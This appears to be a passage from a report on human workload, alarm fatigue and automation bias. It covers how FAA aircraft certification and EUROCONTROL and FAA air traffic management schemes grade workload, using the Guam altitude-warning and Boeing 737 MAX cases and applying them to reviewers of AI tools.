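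In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA with stricter methods. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance. They estimated the crossover point at 65%, close to the earlier 70%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Only two studies, both from the same research group and with very similar tasks, showed any harm from an aid. Without them, there would have been no crossover point to estimate. The experiment with the gauge showed that unreliable aids can do harm, but 70% is a rough figure from a small and uneven set of studies.

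Reliability is also a poor guide when errors are rare. At our desk, a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of items but catch no errors. The flagging tool from the previous section was also right about 95% of the time when 1% of items were faulty, though most of its flags were false. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when they assessed the FAA's conflict probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether aircraft will come too close together. Its reliability was above their range for the crossover point when they counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no alert, and below that range when they counted none. A buyer of review tools therefore can't treat 70% as a pass mark, especially since the seller may decide which of these cases to count.

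### The altitude warning at Guam

An organisation that finds false alarms too distracting can switch the alarm off, as happened at Guam before Korean Air Flight 801 crashed there. The airport's radar system included a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts a controller when an aircraft flies too low or seems about to. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that staff changed the settings to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. From February 1995 the warning worked only in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar, less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles. Flight 801 crashed well within the area where the warning no longer worked.

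The staff had reportedly meant the change to be temporary, but the NTSB found no document recording the agreement. An evaluation in July 1995 mentioned that the warning was inhibited, and new software introduced in April 1996 kept the same settings. The change was still in force two and a half years after it began. After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings and restored the warning within 17 days, although it still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or more than 6,000 a year. The staff's wish for relief was understandable, but they should have repaired the warning instead of inhibiting it.

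The NTSB concluded that a working warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. According to the FAA copy of the findings, that was enough time for the approach controller to tell the tower, the tower to tell the crew and the crew to respond. The warning was one of several defences, and inhibiting it mattered only because the others also failed. The inhibition was a contributing factor, while the probable cause was the captain's poorly briefed and executed approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor and challenge him.

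The controller at Guam never received the warning, so research on how people respond to alarms would not detect this kind of harm. An organisation would have to check its settings and records to find it. After the crash, the FAA flew test aircraft at 23 sites and found another area where warnings were inhibited, at Florence in South Carolina, that it hadn't known about.

### Whether controllers stop responding

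Alarm fatigue seems especially likely in air traffic control, because so many alerts are of little use. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. The estimates were based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African control centre to be false.

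Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. For each alert, they checked whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly, and whether the aircraft came too close together (a loss of separation). Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses to true ones or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

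The student experiment had almost the same proportion of false alarms, 44%, so that alone can't explain why the results differed. In that experiment, the alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten and the gauge was hard to read. Controllers are trained to watch traffic continuously and can often see a conflict coming, so they need the alert mainly as a backup. A reviewer who reads every item before looking at the tool's flags is in a similar position. A reviewer who goes straight to the flags has no judgment of her own to compare them with, so the field study's results are little reassurance in her case. The field study also doesn't show what happens when nearly every alert is false, as in West Africa.

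### Automation bias and complacency

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. In an early study of computer-aided diagnosis, clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

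Complacency, a closely related term, means checking a system too little when it seems to work well. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links complacency to advice the system fails to give and uses "automation bias" only for incorrect advice. By this distinction, a reviewer who approves an error the tool didn't flag is complacent, and one who makes a false correction because the tool recommended it shows automation bias. Other writers use the terms more loosely, so a study of "automation bias" may measure either or both.

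Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. In the experiments they review, people often failed to notice when a usually reliable system went wrong if they had other tasks to do, but did much better when monitoring the system was their only task. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented the problem.

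This makes sense if attention is scarce. A person with three tasks takes time away from the one that seems to need the least attention, which is usually the one with reliable automation. Kahn and colleagues describe a former president of Tesla who tested the company's driver-assistance system and wrote that he missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. With nothing else to do, he might have watched the road out of boredom. At our desk, a reviewer who approves every item unread is right 95% of the time and gains nearly the whole day for other work, so in most cases she sees nothing wrong with doing this.

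But more workload doesn't always increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that time pressure, difficulty, workload and stress can increase or reduce it. Medical researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, particularly when checking the advice was complicated. When the miss-prone alarm in the gauge experiment wrongly stayed silent, the students, who had two tasks, accepted its silence only 5% of the time. But they knew it would miss failures, and it missed 80% of them. A tool that misses one error in a hundred gives its users much less reason to be suspicious, so they may check it less.

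### Too little work

Reducing reviewers' workload to prevent overload can also lead them to miss errors. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand also loses the skill to do so, even though the occasions when she must take over are likely to be the most difficult.

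The vigilance decrement is the gradual decline in attention during long watches. One influential explanation is that sustained attention is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, so even a quiet shift can be exhausting, as the German power-grid dispatchers found. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, caution that this explanation needs more testing on complex, realistic tasks, such as operating several drones, where people switch between activities instead of watching one display. Document review seems closer to operating drones than to watching one display, since each item at least differs from the last.

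The FAA design guidance chapter *Automation* concludes that people can't stay aware of a system's state passively, and tells designers to give them meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Operators who are less actively involved may respond more slowly in an emergency and lose relevant knowledge over time. The guidance doesn't specify how much work is enough, but busywork would help little. A reviewer probably stays more alert if she writes her own assessment of some items before seeing the tool's suggestion than if she clicks to confirm her presence every ten minutes.

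Suppose a better tool cuts the proportion of faulty items at our desk from 5% to 0.5%, with volume back at 40 a day. Only one faulty item a week now reaches the reviewer. If boredom reduces her catch rate from 90% to 50%, she misses 0.1 a day, half the original number. Even if she caught nothing, she would miss 0.2 a day, the same as originally. The danger comes when the tool gets worse without anyone noticing, perhaps after an update or when a new type of document arrives. If 5% of items are faulty again and she still catches only half of them, she misses one a day, five times as many as before the desk had any AI.

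## How aircraft certification grades crew workload

Aircraft regulators count extra workload as a safety problem even if no pilot has made a mistake. Before the FAA approves a new airliner, the manufacturer must work out how the plane's systems could fail and grade each failure by its effects, including extra work for the pilots. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4 Definitions*, a US federal regulation dating from August 2024, defines the more serious grades. The same month, the FAA published *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to apply the definitions. Because the circular is only advisory, manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply.

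### The five grades

The FAA grades failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, the people aboard or others nearby that is caused wholly or partly by one or more failures or errors.

| Grade | Effect on the pilots' workload | Other effects with the same grade | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
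| Minor | Slight increase | Slight loss of safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significant increase | Significant loss of safety margins; possible injuries to passengers | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | So excessive that nobody can rely on the pilots to work accurately or completely | Large loss of safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
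| Catastrophic | Pilots dead or incapacitated | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

A failure condition receives a row's grade if it has any one of the effects listed in that row. A failure that causes excessive workload therefore gets the same grade as one that kills a few passengers, even if the aircraft is still flying normally. The FAA also tells manufacturers to consider whether extra work would leave the pilots less able to cope with bad weather or a second failure.

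The probabilities are averages over the working lives of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 500 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 30 million flight hours. At the maximum allowed probabilities, a minor failure condition would occur 30,000 times, or 60 times per aircraft. A major one would occur 300 times, and many of the aircraft would never experience it. A hazardous one would occur three times in the whole fleet, and a catastrophic one would probably never occur, since the expected number is 0.03.

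These limits apply to each failure condition separately, so a fleet with 20 hazardous failure conditions could have 60 such events. The FAA also requires manufacturers to look for failures that could happen together, because several minor or major ones can combine to create a hazardous or catastrophic one.

### The same failure at three levels of workload

Suppose the 500 aircraft have a system that keeps the fuel in the two wings balanced. The manufacturer expects it to fail once in 500,000 flight hours (a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), or 60 times over the life of the fleet. When it fails, the pilots have to balance the fuel by opening and closing valves.

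If the crew needs to adjust one valve every hour, the extra work is slight and the failure condition is minor. If they need to adjust the valves every few minutes while preparing to land, the increase is probably significant and the failure condition is major. The limit for a major failure condition is about 300 events, so the design still passes.

Now suppose that simulator tests show pilots missing radio calls and leaving checklists unfinished because they are busy with the valves. The failure condition is then hazardous, and 60 events are 20 times the limit. The manufacturer can make the system fail less often or reduce the pilots' work, perhaps by making the fuel drift so slowly that they can ignore it until they land. The three versions differ only in workload, since the system fails equally often in each and nobody gets hurt.

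The boundaries between the grades are vague. The FAA gives a routine change to the flight plan as an example of a slight increase, but sets no number of tasks or minutes at which an increase becomes significant or excessive. It accepts that grading is "necessarily qualitative". Moving a failure from major to hazardous makes its maximum allowed probability 100 times smaller, and meeting that limit can be expensive. The manufacturer proposes the grade, so it has a financial reason to call a heavy workload "significant" rather than "excessive".

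The hazardous grade is easier to test than a feeling of being busy, because observers can check whether pilots complete their tasks and perform them accurately. The FAA's earlier guidance, also called *System Design and Analysis* (1988), had no hazardous grade. It treated excessive workload as a more severe kind of major failure condition, which should be rarer than other major conditions but had no separate limit on how often it could occur.

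### When pilots count as a safeguard

Manufacturers often rely on pilots to stop a failure from becoming an accident. Under paragraph 5.3.5 of the 2024 circular, a manufacturer that does so must verify that the aircraft gives the pilots the warning or other indication they need, that the pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, consider experience with similar aircraft, and work out what would happen if the pilots did the wrong thing or nothing. Complex cases may also need tests in a simulator or in flight.

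The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability that pilots will make an error. Instead, the manufacturer may assume that pilots respond correctly to a failure if the indication is recognisable and the required action doesn't cause excessive workload. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

This assumption can decide whether a design passes. Suppose a valve sticks once in a million flight hours. If the pilots close a second valve within two minutes, the effect is no worse than major. If they don't, the aircraft crashes. If the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will close the second valve in time, the failure condition is major, and a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour is within the limit of about 10⁻⁵. Otherwise, the failure condition is catastrophic, and the valve sticks 1,000 times too often. The FAA would then normally reject the design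 however rarely the valve stuck, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

If the FAA did accept numbers for human error, the manufacturer could multiply them by the probability of the equipment failure. If pilots failed to close the second valve once in 10,000 times, the probability of a crash would be 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below the catastrophic limit, but if they failed once in 100 times, it would be 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. Without such numbers, the analysis treats the pilots as either perfectly reliable or no help at all, and workload is one of the tests used to decide which. A manufacturer that wants to use a human as a safeguard must therefore show that the human has enough capacity for the job.

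This calculation is crude because it ignores the mistakes a crew will sometimes make when its workload is just below excessive. To limit the problem, the FAA says the action must not require exceptional skill or strength, and manufacturers must not use it as a substitute for good design. The action also must not put the pilots' other safety tasks at risk, so a two-minute task can fail the test if the pilots need those two minutes for one of those other tasks.

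The FAA also treats a warning's failure to appear as a failure condition in its own right, normally a major one. It tells manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts and minimize false indications. They may suppress some alerts when a pilot's reaction could be more dangerous than no reaction, for example during take-off. At Guam, by contrast, staff suppressed the altitude warning mainly because it sounded too often.

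### Equipment that adds work without failing

The five grades apply only to failure conditions. If a new cockpit display works perfectly but takes twice as long to read, nothing has failed, so the extra workload normally gets no grade. The same would be true of an AI drafting tool that works as intended but doubles its reviewers' work.

The FAA's definition of an error includes mistakes in a system's requirements or design, and errors as well as failures can cause a failure condition. A display that overloads pilots because its designers misjudged the reading time might therefore count as containing an error. If the designers knew about the extra time and accepted it, it is hard to call it a mistake, but other rules cover that case.

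Section 25.1302 covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has a rule with the same number and subject. Under the European rule, trained pilots must be able to do their tasks safely with each piece of equipment, both on its own and in combination with the rest. The rule applies in normal operation and after a failure. According to EASA's guidance, pilots must be able to do each task accurately and in time, "without unduly interfering with other required tasks", and their total workload must remain acceptable.

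Manufacturers therefore have to say what a new device is for and what work it gives the pilots. They should ask, for example, whether using the device makes other systems harder to operate. If they replace text labels with icons that take longer to understand, they must show that the delay has no unacceptable effect on safety or workload. EASA also warns against relying on training to make up for a poor design. Regulators have accepted this in the past but now consider it often inappropriate.

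While Section 25.1302 concerns the equipment, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1523 Minimum flight crew* requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given the workload on each member. *Appendix D to Part 25* lists six basic functions, such as navigation, communication and avoiding collisions, and ten workload factors that the FAA considers when it decides on the crew size. The factors include the amount of monitoring during the flight, the number and urgency of procedures, and how long the pilots must concentrate, both in normal operation and when something breaks.

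The FAA's advisory circular *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993) describes how to assess crew workload. One method calculates the percentage of time that the pilots are occupied during selected parts of a flight. The FAA considers this useful for visible tasks such as moving controls and entering data, but does not set a safe percentage. Instead, manufacturers usually compare the new cockpit with one that has worked well in service.

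Such a comparison is less useful if the older cockpit had problems, so the FAA tells manufacturers to check that cockpit's record and avoid repeating them. It is also less informative when new automation greatly changes what pilots do, and the manufacturer may then need realistic simulations or test flights.

The test flights are meant to resemble a hard week of work, with bad weather, busy airports, night departures, long shifts with short rests, and equipment that is already out of order at departure. The FAA strongly recommends that some of the pilots come from airlines, because they know the ordinary work better than test pilots do. The pilots compare the workload with that of the older cockpit, mostly by giving structured ratings, while observers record errors, missed messages and trouble with checklists.

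On aircraft that require two pilots, the manufacturer must also show that one pilot can land safely if the other becomes incapacitated at any point. This tests spare capacity. The FAA counted 51 cases of incapacitation in US airline operations between January 1980 and July 1989, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft in every case.

These rules allow a cockpit to add work if the certification team agrees that suitably trained pilots can still do everything in Appendix D. This is sensible, since a new collision warning may be worth the time it takes to read, but it lets manufacturers use up some of the pilots' spare capacity. Small changes to an existing aircraft may also escape a full assessment, because the 1993 guidance mentions changes that would add substantially to a pilot's workload. Several small additions could together take up a lot of time even if none of them seems substantial.

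### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer grades a failure on the assumption that pilots will respond correctly. Two of these aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the original certification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

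Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and in the original version, a false reading from one sensor was enough. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

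Boeing graded unintended activation of MCAS as major. It assumed that pilots would easily notice the movement, immediately counter it, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. That procedure includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

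Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore had to deal with a moving stabiliser and heavier controls, without the warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause.

In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while pulling against the nose-down force. According to the NTSB, several simultaneous alerts can increase workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise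 that ice had blocked the airspeed probes.

The crews responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, used the cutout switches after several nose-down movements and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Shortly before the crash, the electric motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure could work, but Boeing was wrong to assume that any trained crew would use it immediately. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", according to the trade publication AIN's *Test Assumptions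 Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

The NTSB did not measure the pilots' workload, and it noted that training, experience and system design also affect how people respond, so we can't say how much of the delay came from workload. The error in the safety assessment is clearer. If Boeing had concluded that pilots might not respond in time, it would have had to consider a crash as a possible effect. Under the FAA's guidance, a single faulty sensor should not be able to cause a crash.

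The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts pilots might face, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it called for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then for a requirement to install them.

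### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bars the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (FAA, 2021). Under the U.S. Code, manufacturers must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. The requirement covers airliners with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions.

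The FAA lets manufacturers' staff do some certification work on its behalf. Under the Act, it may no longer delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has itself verified the assumptions about human behaviour, according to *Title V ACSAA Section By Section* from Senator Cantwell's office. The 2024 circular also implements an instruction from Congress that manufacturers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.

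Manufacturers now need better evidence that pilots will respond in time. But once the FAA accepts that evidence, the safety analysis still treats the pilots' action as certain, because the agency does not quantify crew error. The Act's requirement on response times also concerns abnormal conditions, so it does little about equipment that adds work to ordinary flights.

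## How air traffic management grades controller workload

Air traffic management starts its assessment with a change to the system, whereas aircraft certification grades extra workload only when something has failed. EUROCONTROL's 2001 requirements, known as ESARR 4, oblige air traffic services to look for hazards whenever they change equipment, procedures or the work people do. A new alert tool for controllers therefore needs a risk assessment even if everyone expects it to work as designed.

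The assessment also has to cover how the new part interacts with the rest of the system. If controllers who use the tool phone the neighbouring sector more often, the assessment should include the neighbours' extra work. But ESARR 4 excludes organisational and management changes, which EUROCONTROL covers in separate requirements. ESARR 4 therefore covers a tool that increases each controller's workload, but perhaps not a reorganisation that increases it by reducing the number of controllers.

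### How ESARR 4 classifies workload

EUROCONTROL tells assessors to consider how a hazard affects workload, people's ability to do their jobs, aircraft, ground equipment and the service as a whole. The assessors then choose one of five severity classes. Class 1 covers accidents, class 2 serious incidents, class 3 major incidents and class 4 significant incidents. Class 5 means the hazard has no immediate effect on safety.

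EUROCONTROL lists increased workload for controllers or pilots as an example of class 4, the mildest class that counts as an effect on safety. It doesn't say how large the increase must be, and workload doesn't appear among its examples for classes 1 to 3, so a controller with slightly too much to do and one who is overwhelmed seem to belong in the same class.

Workload can still lead to a higher class indirectly, by making it harder for a controller to manage an incident. When two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance controllers must keep between them, the class depends on how much of that distance is left and on whether the controller or crew can manage the situation.

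| Separation left | Controller or crew in control | Not fully in control |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the minimum | Class 4 | Class 3 |
| Less than half the minimum | Class 3 | Class 2 |

Suppose the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles and two aircraft pass 3 miles apart. If the controller saw the conflict coming and is already turning one of them away, the incident is class 4. If she is busy with something else and hasn't noticed, it is class 3, although the aircraft are just as far apart.

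### The worst credible effect

A hazard can have several effects, and the worst credible one determines its class. EUROCONTROL asks assessors to argue for the most probable effect under the worst-case scenario. Almost any hazard in air traffic control could conceivably end in a collision, so using the worst imaginable effect would put nearly everything in class 1 and make the classes useless for setting priorities.

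The severity class of a workload hazard depends heavily on the scenario. If a screen freezes for a minute on a quiet night, the controller may only need to make a few extra radio calls, which is class 4. During the morning rush, the same fault might credibly leave her unable to keep track of converging aircraft, which is class 3 or 2. An assessor who considered only the quiet night would put the hazard in too mild a class. EUROCONTROL therefore ties the class to the system's operating environment, including the airspace, the people and the technology in use.

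EUROCONTROL expected countries to work out the missing probability limits for classes 2 to 5 from their own incident records. A class 4 grade for workload therefore had no common European limit, whereas the comparable grade in aircraft certification allows about one occurrence in 1,000 flight hours.

Air traffic services also have to check that a change meets its safety objectives before and while they introduce it, and for as long as they use it. These checks are useful for workload, which may be quite different in practice from what the designers assumed. For example, a service that expected ten alerts an hour can count them and find that it gets 30.

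### Five grades of controller workload

ESARR 4's examples describe air traffic management as a whole and don't always suit a single piece of equipment. *Severity Classification Scheme*, part of the guidance for EUROCONTROL's Safety Assessment Methodology, therefore adds more detailed indicators. One grades the workload, stress and working conditions of controllers and flight crews, and another grades their ability to cope with adverse conditions, such as bad weather.

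| Class | Effect of workload, stress or working conditions | Ability to cope with adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Unaffected |
| 4 | Abilities slightly impaired | Slightly reduced |
| 3 | Ability significantly impaired | Significantly reduced |
| 2 | Unable to perform tasks effectively | Greatly reduced |
| 1 | Unable to perform tasks at all | Unable to cope |

In air traffic management, workload can reach any class without an incident between aircraft. The grades depend on what controllers can still do rather than how busy they feel. A controller who feels calm but has stopped checking half his aircraft would be in class 3 or 2, so assessors would need to observe controllers' work as well as ask them about it.

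The scheme comes closest to measuring spare capacity in its column on adverse conditions. With a new tool, a controller may manage ordinary traffic well but have no time left for a thunderstorm that forces 15 aircraft to change course. According to the guidance, assessors should use this column to identify the worst credible effect, but the note under the table is worded so confusingly that it could mean the opposite.

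Other indicators cover how long the hazard lasts, how many aircraft it affects, how easily people can detect it, and whether they have time and backup equipment to recover. The indicators will often suggest different classes for the same hazard. *Severity Classification Scheme* suggests first assuming the most severe class, but warns that this "may be over-conservative" if the indicators that suggest a milder class matter more. It tells assessors to record all the results so they can revisit them as the design develops.

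The guidance also describes the scheme as an aid to subjective judgement and the indicators as prompts, not terms in a formula. This is sensible, since the table doesn't explain how to tell a slight impairment from a significant one. If the controllers in an assessment group say "significant" and the engineers say "slight", the group should record both views. They may be imagining different amounts of traffic, and drawing a tree of the events that could follow the hazard can reveal this.

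### What replaced ESARR 4 in EU law

A 2011 regulation brought ESARR 4 into EU law, and Regulation 2017/373 repealed that regulation in 2020, according to *ESARR4* (2022), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

EASA's guidance on the current regulation covers the safety assessment of changes to the functional system (ATS.OR.205) separately from the safety criteria for judging those changes (ATS.OR.210). EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance. It says both documents are meant to help national authorities and service providers apply the regulation in the same way.

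Because the functional system includes people as well as equipment, a tool that changes controllers' work changes the system. If the tool adds work that could lead to a harmful effect, that work also fits the regulation's definition of a hazard. Increased workload was an example of class 4 severity in 2001, but the regulation's definitions don't assign workload to a severity class, so the old example doesn't establish that it is class 4 in EU law now. Assessors can still use EUROCONTROL's indicators as a reminder of what to look for, but a provider has to judge the change by the safety criteria in the current regulation.

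### How the FAA's grades changed

In the United States, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2016) graded controller workload directly for hazards that involve air traffic equipment, and the 2022 version kept the same grades. The 2026 version instead defines severity by how much time people have to react and how close they come to an accident.

| Grade | Controller workload, 2016 and 2022 | General criterion, 2026 |
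|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Slight increase | Little or no effect on services, and no immediate safety consequences |
| Minor | Significant increase | Someone must act, but has ample time or distance to avoid an accident or incident |
| Major | Large increase | An accident is possible without a timely response, but never becomes imminent |
| Hazardous | No entry | An accident is imminent without immediate action, or one occurs without deaths or substantial damage to the aircraft |
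| Catastrophic | No entry | An accident kills at least one person |

Even in the older editions, workload alone was not enough for either of the two most severe grades. The workload grades also applied only to equipment. The row for air traffic services had no workload entry, so assessors had no comparable way to grade a new procedure that doubled the number of phone calls a controller had to make.

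All three editions also list typical equipment problems with a suggested grade for each. The older editions often gave increased workload as the reason for the grade, but these workload entries were gone by July 2026. Most of the suggested grades stayed the same, but some became milder in certain conditions.

| Problem | 2016 and 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Minimal, because of a slight increase in workload | Minimal or no safety impact, because they are only an operational nuisance |
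| Loss of voice links on the ground | Minor, because of a significant increase in workload | Minor, because of a conflict on the ground that needs no evasive action |
| Loss of automatic coordination between facilities | Minor, because of a significant increase in workload | Minimal in low to normal traffic; Minor in heavy traffic, because aircraft may come closer together |
| Loss of one radio frequency in heavy traffic | Major, because of a large increase in workload and a smaller safety margin | Major in poor visibility, because pilots may have to act to avoid a collision; at most Minor in good visibility |

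The FAA's manual no longer grades workload as an effect in its own right, though it still lists workload among the factors that can contribute to human error. The closest effect it still describes is the loss of automatic coordination. When controllers have to hand over aircraft manually in light traffic, the FAA says this makes their operations more complex but has no other safety consequence.

The new criteria use how close two aircraft came, which radar can measure, whereas the older editions never defined a "large" increase in workload. For aircraft in the air, the FAA's examples of Major incidents involve distances of 100 to 500 feet, and incidents below 100 feet are usually Hazardous. Two assessors are more likely to agree on these distances than on how hard a controller was working.

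Assessors can measure the distance between aircraft only after an incident. Before a service introduces a new tool, they have to imagine how the extra work could lead to a conflict and estimate how close the aircraft would come. They still have to judge how much the work would impair the controllers, but only as one step in that assessment. If assessors can't describe a plausible conflict, they grade the extra work Minimal, however heavy it is.

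### One alert tool under each scheme

Suppose a control centre installs an AI tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool detects nearly every real conflict, but it also gives each controller 20 false alerts an hour. Checking each false alert takes 36 seconds, which adds 12 minutes of work an hour. If a controller's other tasks take 30 minutes an hour, as in a quiet sector, the total is 42 minutes, but if they take 51 minutes, as in a busy sector, the controller has 63 minutes of work for every hour.

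| Scheme | Quiet sector | Busy sector |
|---|---|---|
| ESARR 4 | Class 4 for increased workload | Class 4 for increased workload; class 3 or 2 if a loss of separation is credible |
| EUROCONTROL's workload indicator | Class 4 for slightly impaired abilities | Class 3 or 2 for impaired work, with no loss of separation needed |
| FAA, 2016 and 2022 | Minimal for a slight increase in workload | Minor or Major for a significant or large increase in workload |
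| FAA, 2026 | Minimal for an operational nuisance | Minimal for an operational nuisance; higher only if a more serious conflict is credible |

Under ESARR 4, workload alone can make a hazard class 4, but no more severe. To justify a higher severity, assessors have to describe an incident the workload could lead to. They might argue that a controller who is still checking a false alert could fail to notice two aircraft converging. If the minimum separation is 5 miles and the aircraft could credibly pass 2 miles apart with nobody in control, the hazard is class 2.

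Assessors who use EUROCONTROL's more detailed indicator don't need this scenario. The controller in the busy sector has 63 minutes of work for every hour, so she must hurry or leave something out. The hazard would be class 3 if simulations showed that this significantly impaired her ability to do the job, and class 2 if they showed that she could no longer do it effectively.

This example also shows why *Severity Classification Scheme* warns against always taking the most severe result. One indicator is how long a hazard lasts, and "almost permanent" is class 1. The tool is always on, so its false alerts would be class 1 by that indicator. Taking the most severe result would put them in the same class as a mid-air collision, even in the quiet sector where they only annoy the controller.

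Under the older FAA editions, false alarms started at Minimal, but assessors could choose a higher grade if the circumstances justified it. Twelve extra minutes of work an hour might well be a large increase for a controller with only nine minutes to spare, which would make the hazard Major even if no aircraft came into conflict.

The 2026 edition still lets assessors depart from the suggested grades, but an increase in workload no longer gives them a direct reason to do so. They would have to show that the false alerts could lead to a more serious conflict. Two aircraft 2 miles apart are separated by more than 12,000 feet, far more than the 500 feet in the FAA's examples. Judged by distance, the incident that was class 2 under ESARR 4 would be Minor. The assessors could argue for Major if the aircraft would have collided without a timely response.

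### Why the choice of effect matters

In older editions of the FAA manual, a workload grade could affect whether air traffic services were allowed to introduce a change. The FAA combined severity and likelihood in a matrix that rated risk as low, medium or high, and air traffic services had to reduce any high risk before introducing the change. A Major effect was a high risk if it was "frequent", meaning that it occurred at least once in 1,000 operations.

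Suppose the tool causes a large increase in workload during one operation in 100. If the assessors grade this increase as Major, the risk is high and the centre may not introduce the tool as it is. If they instead grade only the conflicts that the extra work might cause, and expect a Major conflict once in a million operations, the risk on the same matrix is medium, which is acceptable as long as the centre monitors it. If they treat the false alerts as a nuisance with Minimal severity, the risk is low no matter how many alerts there are.

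The estimate of one in a million would also be hard to defend for a new tool. The FAA prefers data or modelling, and allows expert judgement where neither is available. It warns against assuming that something won't happen because it hasn't happened before. The field study of conflict alerts at five US facilities gives some support to a low estimate, but much less for a busy controller who relies on the tool to find conflicts.

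Assessors also have to avoid counting the controller's attention twice. The FAA tells them to judge severity in light of existing controls, which are anything that already reduces a hazard's causes or effects. The examples in the FAA's 2022 edition include controllers scanning their radar screens and intervening when they see a problem. The false alerts take 12 minutes an hour that the controller could have used for scanning, so an assessor shouldn't assume she would notice every conflict in time. The FAA accepts only controls that have proved effective, so the centre should check that controllers still scan well enough with the tool running.

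All three FAA editions rate the loss of alerts as Major and false alarms as Minimal. This gives designers a reason to accept many false alarms to miss fewer conflicts, which is usually a good trade for a single alert. But false alarms can also lead to a loss of alerts, as the inhibited altitude warning at Guam showed. Controllers may become so tired of the AI tool that the centre turns it off or narrows its range. An assessor who thinks this likely should include it as a credible effect of the false alarms, which could then be rated Major even under the 2026 criteria.

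## How workload is recorded as a cause of error and given a number

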